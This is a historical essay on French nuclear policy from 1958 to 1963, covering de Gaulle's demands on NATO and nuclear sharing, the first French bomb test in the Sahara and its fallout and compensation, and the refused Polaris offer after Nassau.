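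Eisenhower replied on 20 October. He accepted that the threat was now worldwide, but he would not adopt a system that gave other allies the impression that the three powers were deciding vital matters without them. He was willing to talk, and talks opened in Washington on 4 December at a fairly modest level. Robert Murphy, a deputy under secretary, represented the United States; the ambassador, Hervé Alphand, represented France; and the chargé d'affaires, Lord Hood, represented Britain.

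Alphand had to defend a proposal he evidently could not explain in detail. In the American minutes, another *Memorandum of Conversation* in Foreign Relations of the United States, he denied that France wanted a directorate or a veto and said it wanted regular consultation, leading to common positions and joint military planning. When Murphy asked whether this meant contingency plans for every country in the Middle East, Alphand said yes. Murphy replied that this went far beyond consultation and would need a large staff. Hood warned that the Italians and Germans considered themselves of comparable stature. He also disputed the French example of Lebanon, saying the trouble there had been a disagreement over policy, not a lack of consultation.

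Murphy then asked about the threat in the third point. Alphand first said that France reserved the right to "denounce" NATO, then retreated to saying that revision might prove necessary. Speaking off the record, he said that de Gaulle had in mind the wartime relationship of Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin, from which the Allies had excluded him, and wanted something similar with Eisenhower and Macmillan.

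De Gaulle was clearer when he saw Dulles again in mid-December. According to the minutes in Foreign Relations of the United States, he complained that an atomic war could break out without anyone consulting France. He left West Germany out of the proposed group because it was divided, had no settled frontiers and played no part outside Europe. He said France would not break NATO, but it would not accept missile bases, atomic stockpiles or integrated air defence without control over them. Dulles again offered informal consultation and rejected any structure that gave one country a veto over others. He added that even the President could not use American forces against the will of Congress. De Gaulle later remarked that a common Western policy in Morocco and Tunisia "would necessarily be a French policy", which suggests that he did not expect to compromise there himself.

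A second round of talks in April 1959 dealt with Africa. According to the State Department, Joxe called the start "auspicious" and wanted to take home enough progress to head off further negative moves by de Gaulle. In June the Americans offered exploratory military talks on Africa, but France did not respond, even though it had asked for joint military planning.

### What Washington would not give

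By then de Gaulle had written to Eisenhower again. The *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower* of 25 May 1959 announced separate French commands for the Mediterranean and for Africa, then turned to nuclear weapons. De Gaulle made two separate complaints about them. The first was that "America intends to keep her secrets, vis-à-vis France", which forced the French to discover them at enormous cost. He expressed only regret about this, though he said that things would look quite different if the United States had shared its achievements.

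His second complaint, which did come with demands, was that the United States alone decided whether to use its atomic weapons. He argued that France faced immediate destruction in an atomic war, whichever side started it, and could not entrust its survival entirely to another state, however friendly. France must therefore take part in any allied decision to use atomic missiles. Until this was agreed, it would not allow such weapons on its territory unless it had "complete and permanent control over them".

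In his *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower*, Douglas Dillon reduced de Gaulle's requests to three: that the allies work with France on nuclear matters and give it a say in whether to fire the weapons, that they agree on a shared line towards regions such as Africa, and that the three powers hold regular talks about the rest of the world. He wrote that the United States was "unwilling or unable to meet fully these requests". He doubted that any letter would satisfy de Gaulle, but feared that a flat refusal would provoke drastic action. He therefore advised Eisenhower to acknowledge de Gaulle's letter briefly, call the subjects important and suggest discussing them in person if a summit took place. Eisenhower sent the State Department's draft almost unchanged.

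"Unwilling or unable" was accurate. Washington was unable to do more largely because of the law Congress had passed in 1958. Eisenhower resented this, and told Christian Herter, Dulles's successor, that "we are handcuffed when the Congress places senseless limitations on the Executive", according to *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in Foreign Relations of the United States. But Congress had not forbidden him to set up a three-power council, which he refused because of the other allies. Kohler later argued in a review that the French plan took no account of the recovery of Germany and Italy, ignored the military importance of the smaller members, and would weaken America's other defence treaties. Dulles had also told de Gaulle that West Germany must be tied to the West in as many ways as possible, and a council that ranked it below France would have done little to achieve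 that.

American officials also believed that the French overestimated Britain's say over American nuclear weapons. Kohler wrote that the United States could not give France a veto over American nuclear weapons around the world, and that it had probably failed to dispel the French "illusion" that Britain had one. Britain did have a 1952 understanding that the use of American bases on its soil in an emergency would be a joint decision, but this was much less than de Gaulle was asking for.

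Spaak, NATO's secretary general, caused some alarm in July 1959 by assuming that France would now get the same terms as Britain. In a telegram correcting this assumption, the State Department explained the substantial progress test, asked that Spaak be told promptly of its concern, and pointed out that recent congressional hearings on supplying reactor fuel to France had made attitudes in Congress very clear. It also rejected new machinery for consultation because NATO's council already served the purpose. Officials evidently worried that if Spaak expected a better offer, de Gaulle would expect one too, and would then feel cheated.

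### American warheads in France

The dispute over custody soon affected seven squadrons of American fighter aircraft in France, which Herter considered useless without nuclear warheads. When he visited Paris in the spring of 1959, the prime minister, Michel Debré, told him that de Gaulle would not allow the warheads into France until they had settled three other matters: the tripartite organisation, American support over Algeria, and nuclear equality for France. Eisenhower and Herter saw no logical connection between these matters and the warheads, but the Americans badly wanted the warheads in France and needed French permission, which clearly gave de Gaulle leverage.

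The Americans moved the aircraft instead. Kohler later counted nine squadrons that left France so that the United States could arm them with nuclear weapons elsewhere.

Eisenhower went to Paris in September and made the most generous offer of the exchange. The *Memorandum of Conversation* of their private talk, in Foreign Relations of the United States, records his promise never to start an atomic war without consulting his principal allies, except in a surprise attack, with bombers already overhead. He was willing to study world strategy with de Gaulle and Macmillan and to try to reach joint decisions. He did not want to "institutionalize" this, but he offered a direct telephone line like the one to London. He also called the atomic secrecy law a mistake and regretted that France would have to spend heavily and explode a bomb before it could receive help. De Gaulle answered that he was not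 asking for anything.

On 21 September Eisenhower made a further offer in his *Letter from President Eisenhower to President de Gaulle*. If France stored American warheads for its own and American forces, there could be a firm agreement that neither would use them without French consent. This would have given France a veto over the nuclear weapons on its territory, much as Britain had over the use of American bases. The Americans would keep custody and France could not fire the weapons on its own decision, so the offer fell short of the control de Gaulle had demanded. But it addressed his fear that the United States might launch an atomic war from French soil without asking him.

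De Gaulle replied in October with a larger demand. He wrote that an arrangement would be possible as soon as the allies agreed that launching an atomic war "anywhere in the world" would require a joint decision by the United States, Britain and France. This removed the ambiguity in the 1958 memorandum. Alphand had told the Americans that France did not want a veto, but de Gaulle was now asking for one over the entire American nuclear arsenal. No president could have agreed to that, and de Gaulle would probably not have accepted the same restriction on French weapons.

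In November de Gaulle wrote to Eisenhower with a more general argument for a French bomb. He argued that France had to arm itself from its own resources because its allies did not trust it enough to help. He also thought American policy might change over the many years the programme would take. The United States had not entered the First World War until 1917, or the Second until Germany had occupied France for eighteen months. This second argument would have applied even if Washington had shared all its secrets.

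### The submarine reactor

The help with submarine propulsion that Dulles offered in July 1958 was the only nuclear assistance the Americans moved some way towards delivering. France had been interested in it since the NATO summit of December 1957. The substantial progress test did not rule it out, but Congress could still block it.

*Paper Prepared in the White House* (1959), in Foreign Relations of the United States, describes two possibilities that American officials were working on by March 1959: unclassified aid in the form of material, which was nearly ready, and a complete reactor. Worries about French security had delayed the reactor, so France had agreed to run the project through its armed forces, which the Americans had cleared, instead of the CEA. Officials thought this project might also go forward within two weeks. The paper named two remaining dangers. Senator Clinton Anderson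 of the Joint Committee opposed the sale, encouraged by Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the American navy's reactor programme, who regarded the submarine as the last major secret. France was also withdrawing its Mediterranean fleet from NATO's wartime command, which was no legal obstacle but gave Anderson an argument against the sale.

In April, Herter and John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, dropped the sale of a reactor and settled on supplying only fuel. McCone told Herter that most of his fellow commissioners opposed even reopening negotiations on the reactor, although security in the French defence ministry now seemed adequate. He could find a majority only for the fuel. Farley's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Herter also thought the moment wrong because of the fleet. Livingston Merchant, the assistant secretary for Europe, had been telling the French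 that the delays were bureaucratic, legal and security matters, though he was confident that they "got the point". He warned that de Gaulle cared a great deal about the submarine and believed that Dulles had made him a commitment.

Herter then told de Gaulle that withdrawing the fleet had ended any chance of persuading Congress. This was partly true, but it left out the opposition inside the Commission, which McCone had presented as the first difficulty. Blaming the withdrawal made the refusal look like de Gaulle's own doing.

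The agreement of May 1959 therefore covered only fuel for a land-based prototype, spread over ten years. In April 1960 Francis Perrin of the CEA told McCone that France had only one facility where it could test the fuel elements under radiation, and that another agreement with the United States barred military use of that facility. He therefore asked to do the tests in America. According to the State Department's record, McCone thought they could find a solution. The prototype, at Cadarache in Provence, started up in 1964 with American uranium. Meanwhile, the Kennedy administration had announced that it would sell France a nuclear submarine after all. Time warned that Congress might still block the sale, and France never received the submarine.

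At the same meeting in 1960, Goldschmidt asked whether the United States might supply enriched uranium for weapons, because the French enrichment plant would be so expensive. McCone made no promises, but he distinguished between material and design information and said the climate might conceivably be better the following year. The 1961 defence agreement ruled out supplying enriched uranium for weapons.

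### Did de Gaulle want the Americans to agree?

Two men who knew de Gaulle gave opposite accounts of his motives. Spaak wrote in his memoirs that de Gaulle had wanted a share in leading the alliance and never forgave the refusal. He hid his disappointment, never mentioned the proposals again, and decided to destroy the organisation that stood in his way. Alain Peyrefitte, de Gaulle's information minister, wrote in *C'était de Gaulle* (1994) that de Gaulle told him the memorandum was only a means of diplomatic pressure. De Gaulle said he had been looking for a way out of NATO and had asked for something he was certain the Americans and British would refuse: "j'ai demandé la lune" (I asked for the moon). Their refusal then allowed him to leave step by step.

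The letters show that Spaak was wrong to think de Gaulle needed only one refusal. De Gaulle repeated his proposals to Dulles in December 1958 and to Eisenhower in May and October 1959. In August 1960, during the crisis in the newly independent Congo, he complained that Eisenhower's latest ideas for consultation were too restrictive, and proposed that the three leaders meet in September to plan joint action and reorganise the alliance. According to the summary of the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Nuclear Sharing'* (1960), the Americans were considering a French offer that same month of full cooperation in NATO in return for Polaris missiles without warheads, so at least some people in Paris still wanted a deal.

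Other evidence supports Peyrefitte's version. France never sent the two missing papers and never took up the military talks on Africa. When the three foreign ministers met in New York in September 1960, after de Gaulle had complained again about the lack of consultation, the French had very little to say, according to Kohler. De Gaulle also began withdrawing the fleet in March 1959, while the talks were continuing. But Peyrefitte was recording a private remark that de Gaulle made years later, when it was more flattering to say he had planned the refusal.

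De Gaulle probably wanted the seat, did not expect to get it on his terms, and saw early on that a refusal would also be useful. His terms make it hard to see him simply as a rebuffed ally. In the summer of 1959 Pierre de Leusse, the French ambassador to NATO, told his American counterpart that the key issue was French participation in decisions on using atomic weapons. Burgess's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that de Leusse insisted the issue was not manufacturing secrets. Even if Congress had given France everything it gave Britain, de Gaulle would still have lacked the veto he was asking for, because Britain did not have one either.

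## How did France build and test a bomb without American help?

France made its first bomb from plutonium, which it could produce with its own uranium, reactors and chemists. A uranium bomb would have needed an enrichment plant, which France did not have, and Washington had vetoed French talks with Britain about getting one. The United States sold some enriched uranium abroad but forbade buyers to use it in weapons.

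### Why plutonium came first

Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 react almost identically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight. The usual method in the 1950s repeated a small separation step thousands of times and used enormous amounts of electricity. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can dissolve the used fuel and separate the two chemically. They have to work by remote control behind thick shielding because the fuel is dangerously radioactive, but the chemistry is much easier to master than enrichment. Graphite reactors like those in the 1952 plan also didn't need enriched fuel.

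CEA prospectors found a rich uranium deposit in the Limousin, in central France, in 1948, and the agency started its first small reactor, Zoé, that December. A year later Goldschmidt's team extracted the first few milligrams of French plutonium from Zoé's fuel. The French programme drew partly on what Goldschmidt had learned during the war in the Anglo-American project, which later excluded France.

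The first Soviet and British bombs also used plutonium. China's first bomb, tested in 1964, used enriched uranium because the Soviet Union had helped China build an enrichment plant before the two countries fell out. A new nuclear power's choice of material for its first bomb depended a good deal on what its allies had been willing to supply.

### Marcoule

Pierre Taranger, the CEA's industrial director, oversaw construction of the 1952 plan's reactors at Marcoule. The first, G1, started up in January 1956. It was a crude, air-cooled machine, and its fans used more electricity than it generated. G2 followed in July 1958 and G3 in 1959, both several times more powerful. The chemical firm Saint-Gobain built the separation plant, UP1, which began operating in 1958. The plutonium for the first bomb came mainly from G1, which had started up two and a half years before G2.

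In November 1959 the CIA expected French plutonium production to reach about 100 kilograms a year by late 1960, enough for ten to twenty bombs, so France was clearly planning more than a single demonstration. Plutonium was still scarce, though. In April 1960 Perrin asked McCone for 40 to 80 kilograms of American plutonium for each loading of an experimental civil reactor. According to the State Department, McCone replied that this was vastly more than the United States had ever supplied to another country. Perrin said the project could go ahead without it, because France expected to have enough of its own by 1962.

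Lieutenant Colonel Warner Farr, an American officer quoted in *France and weapons of mass destruction*, wrote that Israeli scientists probably helped to build G1 and UP1. It is hard to see what they could have added that Goldschmidt's chemists and Saint-Gobain's engineers lacked. But the two programmes were certainly close. Farr also reported that Israeli observers attended French tests and had unrestricted access to the data.

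Buchalet's office, which became the CEA's directorate of military applications in September 1958, was responsible for the weapon itself, according to the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle proceedings. Guillaumat was by then de Gaulle's minister for the armed forces, so the CEA's former administrator was in charge of the defence budget.

### The test of 13 February 1960

The armed forces ran the test through a joint special weapons command under General Charles Ailleret. They had built a base, the Saharan Military Experiments Centre, near the oasis of Reggane, with a firing ground further out in the desert. Officials also considered testing at a disused mine at Argentella, in Corsica, but dropped the idea in 1960 after widespread protests on the island.

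Shortly after seven in the morning on 13 February, the team exploded the bomb on a 100-metre steel tower, 16 kilometres from the command post. The army had placed military equipment at various distances to see how the blast would affect it, and jets flew past to collect radioactive particles. No journalists were present, so the French press had to rely on an eyewitness account of a vast flash, followed 45 seconds later by a shock wave. The test had the code name Gerboise Bleue, or blue jerboa, after a small desert rodent.

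The explosion had a yield of about 70 kilotons, equivalent to 70,000 tonnes of TNT. This was more than the first tests of the three earlier nuclear powers combined.

| Country | First test | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | about 20 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 22 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 25 |
| France | February 1960 | about 70 |

Billaud, who worked on the bomb, gave a lower figure of 60 kilotons. With either figure, the comparison overstates France's achievement, because its designers were working fifteen years after the Americans, when much more about nuclear physics was public. Some experts also suspect that they used extra plutonium to make sure the test succeeded. The bomb was tested on a tower and was not yet a weapon that an aircraft could carry. Time magazine predicted that France would need some years to become militarily significant without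 American help.

France exploded three more bombs above ground at Reggane by April 1961, all under five kilotons. It fired the last, Gerboise Verte, in a hurry during an attempted coup by French generals in Algiers, because the authorities feared the rebels might seize the bomb. The authorities had hoped for a yield of between 6 and 18 kilotons but got less than one. The tests then moved underground to In Ekker, in the Hoggar mountains. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 17 French nuclear tests in Algeria. Eleven of these took place after Algeria became independent in July 1962, because the peace agreement let France keep using its Saharan sites for several years.

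### Reactions abroad

De Gaulle sent congratulations the same morning: "Hurray for France! Since this morning, she is stronger and prouder." Most of the French public seems to have agreed.

African governments had been protesting for months. In November 1959 the United Nations General Assembly had called on France not to hold the test, by 51 votes to 16 with 15 abstentions. Britain and the United States both voted against the resolution. In case reporters asked whether Washington would now put pressure on Paris, officials drafted a reply for Eisenhower saying that the best way to meet the UN's wishes was to pursue the test-ban talks in Geneva (*Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference*, 1959). Alphand had assured American diplomats that a small bomb in the middle of the Sahara would not noticeably increase radioactivity, according to *Foreign Relations of the United States*, but the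 bomb was three times as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

Five days after the test, CIA director Allen Dulles told the National Security Council (1960) that the reaction abroad had been violent. Ghana had frozen $14 million of French assets and was urging Liberia and Guinea to join it in breaking off relations with France. Ghanaian newspapers also attacked the United States and Britain for not stopping the test. Morocco, which claimed the part of the Sahara where France had exploded the bomb, recalled its ambassador and renounced its 1956 accord with France. Japan protested formally. Morocco and the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria) wanted the UN to act, but Dulles reported that other Asian and African states were unenthusiastic.

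The protests did not stop the French programme, but they may have influenced how France tested. Richelson (2006), in *Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program*, lists a CIA report from later that February on how international protest was affecting French plans to test underground. Nigeria was still a British colony in February 1960, which put Britain in an awkward position because it was responsible for people who might be downwind of a test it had declined to condemn at the UN. Britain had set up fallout monitoring there before the test. Anger continued after the first test, and newly independent Nigeria expelled the French ambassador in January 1961, after the third explosion.

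American officials were careful to sound neither pleased nor angry about the test. The State Department's public statement, attached to *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1960), said only that the explosion was "not unexpected", since France had announced its intention to make a bomb independently. On 17 February, in *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1960) said it was "only natural" that first Britain and then France had made a bomb. He attributed this partly to national pride, which he thought sometimes led countries to do unnecessary things, and hoped for an agreement that would stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

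### Did the test make France eligible for American help?

Officials expected reporters to ask Eisenhower whether France now qualified for the same information as Britain. In the same *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference*, they drafted a reply in which he would say only that many factors were involved and that he did not care to go into detail.

The French first sounded out Congress. The Press' *Sharing Atom Secrets* (1960), a New Zealand newspaper report, describes Alphand raising the subject socially with members of the Joint Committee, though he denied having asked for anything. Sources in Washington told the paper that neither the administration nor Congress thought two explosions were enough to meet the substantial progress test. They also mentioned a separate issue, France's refusal to store American warheads without a veto over their use.

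In Paris on 11 April 1960, ten days after the second French explosion, McCone answered Couture's question about France's eligibility. According to the State Department record, he said that the statute and the Joint Committee's report "bar the conclusion" that France had made enough progress to receive help with weapon design. He saw no advantage for France in the American inspection mission Couture had suggested. He also turned down a request for help with underground testing because he said granting it would make the United States look insincere at the Geneva talks. Perrin, speaking only for himself, argued that such help might allow France to join a test ban much sooner.

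McCone overstated what the law required. The statute required "substantial progress" without defining it, and France, which had just exploded a 70-kiloton bomb, could reasonably claim to have made some. The stricter definition came from the committee's report, which was not part of the statute. France did fall short of that definition because, although it had laboratories, plutonium production and a test site, it could not yet make a variety of weapons.

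Eisenhower could still have decided that France qualified and sent an agreement to Congress, but Congress would almost certainly have blocked it. In 1958, senators established that only Britain would qualify for the time being, according to the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *High Court Grants Dayton Passport* (1958). Some had objected that a later administration might apply the condition loosely. Senator Anderson then extended the condition to the non-nuclear parts of weapons, so that no ally could buy what the newsletter called a "do-it-yourself" bomb kit.

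McCone announced the refusal, but he was applying a standard the Joint Committee had set, and Eisenhower chose not to challenge it. When McCone reported back on 22 April, Eisenhower complained that American law was forcing other countries to develop nuclear weapons. According to McCone's *Memorandum of Discussion Between Eisenhower and McCone* (1960), Eisenhower thought it might be possible to prevent this by handling weapons jointly with allies under proper controls. But de Gaulle had already rejected arrangements that left the Americans in control.

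The Eisenhower administration was divided too. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 422d Meeting of the National Security Council* shows that in late 1959 officials could not agree on the wording of one paragraph about nuclear cooperation with France. They studied the question again through the second half of 1960. They worried that whatever they gave France would set a precedent for the other allies, and that France's success would encourage others. According to the State Department, they had still not settled the question when Eisenhower left office.

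According to the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission authorised talks on the more limited 1961 defence agreement three days before McCone told the French that they did not qualify for weapons data. At the hearing on the finished agreement in September 1961, Senator John Pastore of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether it changed the policy of not helping France to develop and test nuclear weapons. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department said that it did not change the policy in any way. Representative James Van Zandt asked whether France would take back the American aircraft it had driven out and return its Mediterranean fleet to NATO. The negotiators had discussed neither subject. His questions suggest that some members would have wanted political concessions from France even if it had met the technical standard.

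### Fallout in Algeria

People lived in the oases of the Touat valley around Reggane, nomads crossed the region, and the army hired local labourers to work at the base. According to official French figures, about 24,000 civilian and military personnel worked at the two Saharan sites. The figures provide much less information about the people who lived nearby, few of whom had dosimeters or medical records.

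Soldiers had little protection, by their own account. After Gerboise Verte, the army sent troops to within a kilometre of the explosion, where they practised manoeuvres on foot and in vehicles for about three hours. Veterans said a shower was the only decontamination they received. According to an internal military history that *Le Parisien* published in 2010, one purpose was to study the physical and psychological effects of atomic weapons on soldiers. This makes it hard to call the exposure an accident, though it does not show how large the doses were.

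The worst known accident happened at In Ekker on 1 May 1962, during an underground test called Béryl. The mountain failed to contain the explosion, and a radioactive cloud passed over the spectators, who included two government ministers. French officials later estimated that nine soldiers, cut off in a contaminated area, had received about 600 millisieverts each, thirty times today's usual annual limit for nuclear workers. Three other underground tests leaked.

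For decades the defence ministry kept most of the records secret and maintained that doses from the tests had been weak. Papers it declassified in 2013 include a map showing that fallout from Gerboise Bleue spread across much of the Sahara and West Africa within days, and that traces reached southern Spain and Sicily after about two weeks. American monitoring stations had also detected radioactivity from the French tests by April 1960, as McCone told Eisenhower. The map shows how far the fallout travelled but not how many people it harmed, since even very small amounts can be detected at that distance.

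The International Atomic Energy Agency sent experts to both sites in 1999 at Algeria's request and published their findings in 2005. At the site of Gerboise Bleue they found caesium-137, a long-lived product of nuclear explosions, at between 20,000 and 2 million becquerels per square metre over about one square kilometre. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) The top of that range exceeds the level at which the Soviet authorities closed land after the Chernobyl accident. The experts nevertheless concluded that visitors and the people of Reggane were not in danger, since nobody lived on the contaminated ground. They were more worried about In Ekker, where radioactive lava from Béryl still lay on the mountainside. The agency called its assessment preliminary, and because it measured only what remained after nearly forty years, it could not reconstruct what people had breathed or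 eaten in 1960.

The French tests are sometimes blamed for fallout from other countries' tests. When Saharan dust containing caesium-137 blew over France in 2021, a French environmental group attributed the caesium to Gerboise Bleue and the French tests that followed. Researchers later compared the plutonium isotopes in the dust and reported in *Science Advances* in 2025 that they matched the worldwide fallout from American and Soviet testing.

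### Compensation and the dispute with Algiers

France passed a compensation law on 5 January 2010, usually called the Morin law after defence minister Hervé Morin. People can claim if they were in one of the listed areas of the Sahara between February 1960 and the end of 1967, or in the French Polynesian test areas at the relevant times, and later developed one of the listed illnesses, which now number 23 and are nearly all cancers. Algerian residents qualify on the same terms as French veterans, and the heirs of people who have died can also apply.

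Claimants do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness. At first, the state could refuse a claim if it judged the risk from the tests "negligible", and it turned down almost everyone on that ground. Parliament removed this exception in 2017. Since the end of 2018, to refuse a claim, the state has had to show that the claimant's dose was below one millisievert a year, the normal limit for the public.

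Several hundred people have received compensation, but in 2021 campaigners could find only one resident of Algeria among them. Elderly villagers and nomads need proof of where they were in the early 1960s and a medical diagnosis, usually in French, and many have neither. The low number of successful Algerian claims is therefore poor evidence that few Algerians fell ill. Nobody has fully studied the health of the population around the sites, so the higher estimates of victims that circulate in Algeria are also hard to check.

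The law compensates individuals for illness but does not cover cleaning up the land. When France left, it buried contaminated vehicles, tools and other waste in the sand. It had also carried out dozens of smaller experiments that scattered plutonium without a nuclear explosion. In 2021 Algeria's minister for veterans, Tayeb Zitouni, accused France of refusing to hand over maps showing where the waste lay. France has released some papers, but a 2008 law permanently closes archives that could help build a nuclear weapon, and the two governments disagree about how much the 2008 law should cover. Algeria set up an agency to rehabilitate the sites in 2021. President Abdelmadjid Tebboune told the newspaper *L'Opinion* in February 2025 that France was still obliged to decontaminate them.

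## Why did de Gaulle refuse Polaris after Nassau?

In December 1962 Kennedy offered France Polaris, a ballistic missile that a submerged submarine could fire. The United States had never offered France such an advanced nuclear delivery system, but de Gaulle turned it down at a press conference less than four weeks later. Kennedy made the offer while dealing with a British emergency, which largely explains its terms.

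### From Rambouillet to Nassau

Britain had planned to keep its bombers useful by arming them with Skybolt, an American missile launched from aircraft. By early December Skybolt was failing its tests, and the Americans wanted to drop it. Macmillan needed a replacement quickly and wanted Polaris.

Macmillan was due to see de Gaulle first, mainly to discuss Europe. Britain had applied in 1961 to join the European Economic Community, and any of its six members could block a newcomer. They met on 15 and 16 December at Rambouillet, a presidential château outside Paris. According to Steininger's *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle*, which draws on the British files, de Gaulle was very reserved but did not directly mention a veto. Macmillan explained Britain's nuclear difficulties without going into possible cooperation with France.

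De Gaulle gave a different account. In Hansard's *Prime Minister and President de Gaulle*, a member of parliament asks Macmillan about de Gaulle's statement that proposals for Franco-British cooperation on nuclear weapons were made at the Rambouillet meeting. The British minutes are probably better evidence than a claim de Gaulle made after the two governments had quarrelled, though they record Macmillan's side.

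John Tuthill, the American representative to the European Communities, thought an Anglo-American Polaris deal would give the French serious doubts about letting Britain into the Common Market. In his *Telegram From the Mission to the European Communities*, sent just before Nassau, he explained that Europeans expected Skybolt to be obsolete soon after 1970. The French could accept a special Anglo-American arrangement with an end date, but Polaris had none. He still expected the British application to succeed, unless Washington offered Polaris without an effective multilateral framework.

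Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau, in the Bahamas, on 19 December. According to Steininger, Kennedy asked whether selling Polaris to Britain would hurt its chances of joining the Common Market. Macmillan said it would make no difference. Kennedy then decided to offer the missiles to France as well, and wrote to de Gaulle from Nassau. By 26 December Macmillan was less confident. He wrote to Edward Heath, his negotiator in Brussels, that he hoped nothing he had done at Rambouillet or Nassau "has increased your difficulties".

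### Britain's terms and France's

Britain would buy the missiles, make its own warheads, build its own submarines and assign the whole force to NATO. A letter of April 1963, printed in Hansard (1963), restated the sale as "Polaris missiles (less warheads)" and added that the Americans would study whether to provide some support facilities. The clause that mattered most to the British, in Kennedy's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, said their submarines would serve the alliance except when the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

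Kennedy offered France "similar" terms, and Time's *France* noted that this did not mean identical ones. Some of the French column below is therefore based on Kennedy's later explanation of the offer.

| Item | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Polaris, on a continuing basis | Polaris |
| Warheads | British-made, with American design data | Not offered; France had none that would fit |
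| Submarines | British-built, with access to American reactor technology | France would have to build them and had no working submarine reactor |
| NATO | Assigned and targeted like Britain's existing bombers | Similar assignment expected |
| Emergencies | Britain could act alone for supreme national interests | The same right |

Britain already had hydrogen bombs and American help with both warheads and submarine reactors. It mainly lacked a missile, which the United States agreed to supply at Nassau.

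France also lacked a suitable warhead and submarine. It had exploded only fission bombs, which were too heavy for Polaris, and did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968. Its prototype submarine reactor was unfinished. Washington had agreed to sell it a $63 million submarine, but according to Time's *Sighted Sub* this was of the Nautilus type, which carried no ballistic missiles. France would have had to store its Polaris missiles for years before it could use them. If it had followed the British model closely, it might also have had to assign to NATO the bombers it was about to deploy, long before the missiles were usable.

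The Nassau statement also committed Britain and the United States to work for a multilateral NATO nuclear force, without specifying its form. During 1963, the State Department promoted a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Each ship would have sailors from several countries so that no government could take it for itself. The main purpose was to give West Germany a part in nuclear defence without giving it a bomb. Steininger reports that British officials privately admitted that the Germans would still be unequal. President Lyndon Johnson let the plan lapse at the end of 1964.

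### Kennedy's "opening"

On 29 December Kennedy hosted Alphand, the French ambassador, for a one-on-one lunch on his yacht at Palm Beach. Two days later, Alphand told his foreign minister that Kennedy saw the Nassau proposal as an "opening", a framework that he hoped France would discuss before deciding anything (Alphand, *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville*, 1962).

Kennedy was generous about national control. The submarines would have entirely French crews, who would follow only French orders if France's paramount interests were threatened and would not need foreign radio systems. For example, he said that if France or Britain acted alone in another Suez or Kuwait and the Soviet Union threatened them with missiles, they could threaten Moscow or Kiev in return. Suez was an odd example, since American pressure on the pound had made Britain stop. Kennedy also accepted that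 France could build a national force alongside Polaris, though he doubted it could afford both.

He was much vaguer about the multilateral force. He did not know who would command it or decide to use it, but he thought it essential to give some Europeans, above all the Germans, "the impression" that they had nuclear weapons at their disposal. Alphand said nobody had ever found a way to do this, and he expected the Germans and others to want their own weapons eventually.

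They also discussed warheads. Kennedy recognised that France was behind Britain, and that nobody could say when French industry would produce a thermonuclear warhead for Polaris. Alphand's impression was that American policy on nuclear help, which had always been negative, could now change, but Kennedy had promised nothing. Any agreement to share warhead designs would also have had to get past Congress, which had considered France ineligible since 1958.

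The American ambassador, Charles Bohlen, returned to Paris in the new year to follow up the offer. De Gaulle said little about it in public. When a journalist at his annual press reception reminded him that Kennedy was offering the missiles, he replied, "Are you really sure?" The Spectator (1963) saw no evident reason for him to accept anything short of warheads. According to Time, he had already told people privately what he thought of the offer, and political gossips expected him to refuse British entry to the Common Market as well.

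French ministers were more encouraging to the British and Americans. On 11 January Heath asked Couve de Murville, the foreign minister, whether France would have political objections to British entry once the economic problems were solved. Couve said emphatically that nothing would prevent it, and he gave George Ball, the American under secretary of state, much the same answer. Heath was delighted. Either Couve was misleading him or de Gaulle had not told Couve what he was about to do. The British suspected bad faith because de Gaulle had chaired a cabinet meeting two days earlier, after which Peyrefitte had announced that de Gaulle would give a "conférence de choc".

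### The nuclear passage of 14 January

De Gaulle spoke for eighty minutes to eight hundred journalists at the Élysée Palace on 14 January. Most English extracts cover only his remarks on the Common Market, but Courrière's report for the radio station RTL, *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle* (1963), includes recordings of much of what he said about Nassau.

De Gaulle began by saying that "La France entend avoir en propre sa défense nationale" (France intends to have a national defence of its own). He immediately added that a country like France could not fight a major modern war alone and of course had allies. But he argued that a great people also needed to keep control of itself and the means to protect that control, because alliances "n'ont pas de vertu absolue" (have no absolute virtue).

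De Gaulle argued that France needed its own force because the United States had become vulnerable to Soviet nuclear weapons. When those weapons could not reach the United States, it could protect Europe at little risk to itself. Now that each side could destroy the other, nobody in the world, and in particular nobody in America, could say "si, où, quand, comment, dans quelle mesure" (if, where, when, how, to what extent) American nuclear weapons would defend Europe. He claimed only that a French government could not be sure of American protection, which is harder to dispute than a claim that the Americans would abandon Europe. He called their weapons the essential guarantee of world peace and praised Kennedy's determination over Cuba three months earlier.

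De Gaulle then described the multilateral force, to which Britain would contribute "les moyens qu'elle a, et ceux qu'elle aura" (the means it has, and those it will have) and the Americans "quelques-uns des leurs" (some of theirs). The summary was hostile but made a fair point, since Britain was assigning its whole strategic force to NATO while most of the American arsenal would remain outside. He said he did not believe anyone thought France could sign such an agreement.

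De Gaulle turned to the missiles only after that. He said buying Polaris would not be useful because France had neither the submarines to launch it nor the thermonuclear warheads to arm it. France would have both one day, but he doubted that Polaris would be worth much by then, and France would probably have missiles of its own design. This forecast was roughly right. France's first missile submarine began patrols in 1972 with French missiles, when the Americans were already replacing Polaris with a newer model. But Polaris still had value, since Britain kept its Polaris force until 1996.

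De Gaulle said France had started late because of the world war, the invasion and their consequences. He did not mention American secrecy in the passage that RTL broadcast, although he had complained about it to Eisenhower in 1959. He may have left it out because a complaint could have sounded like a request for help.

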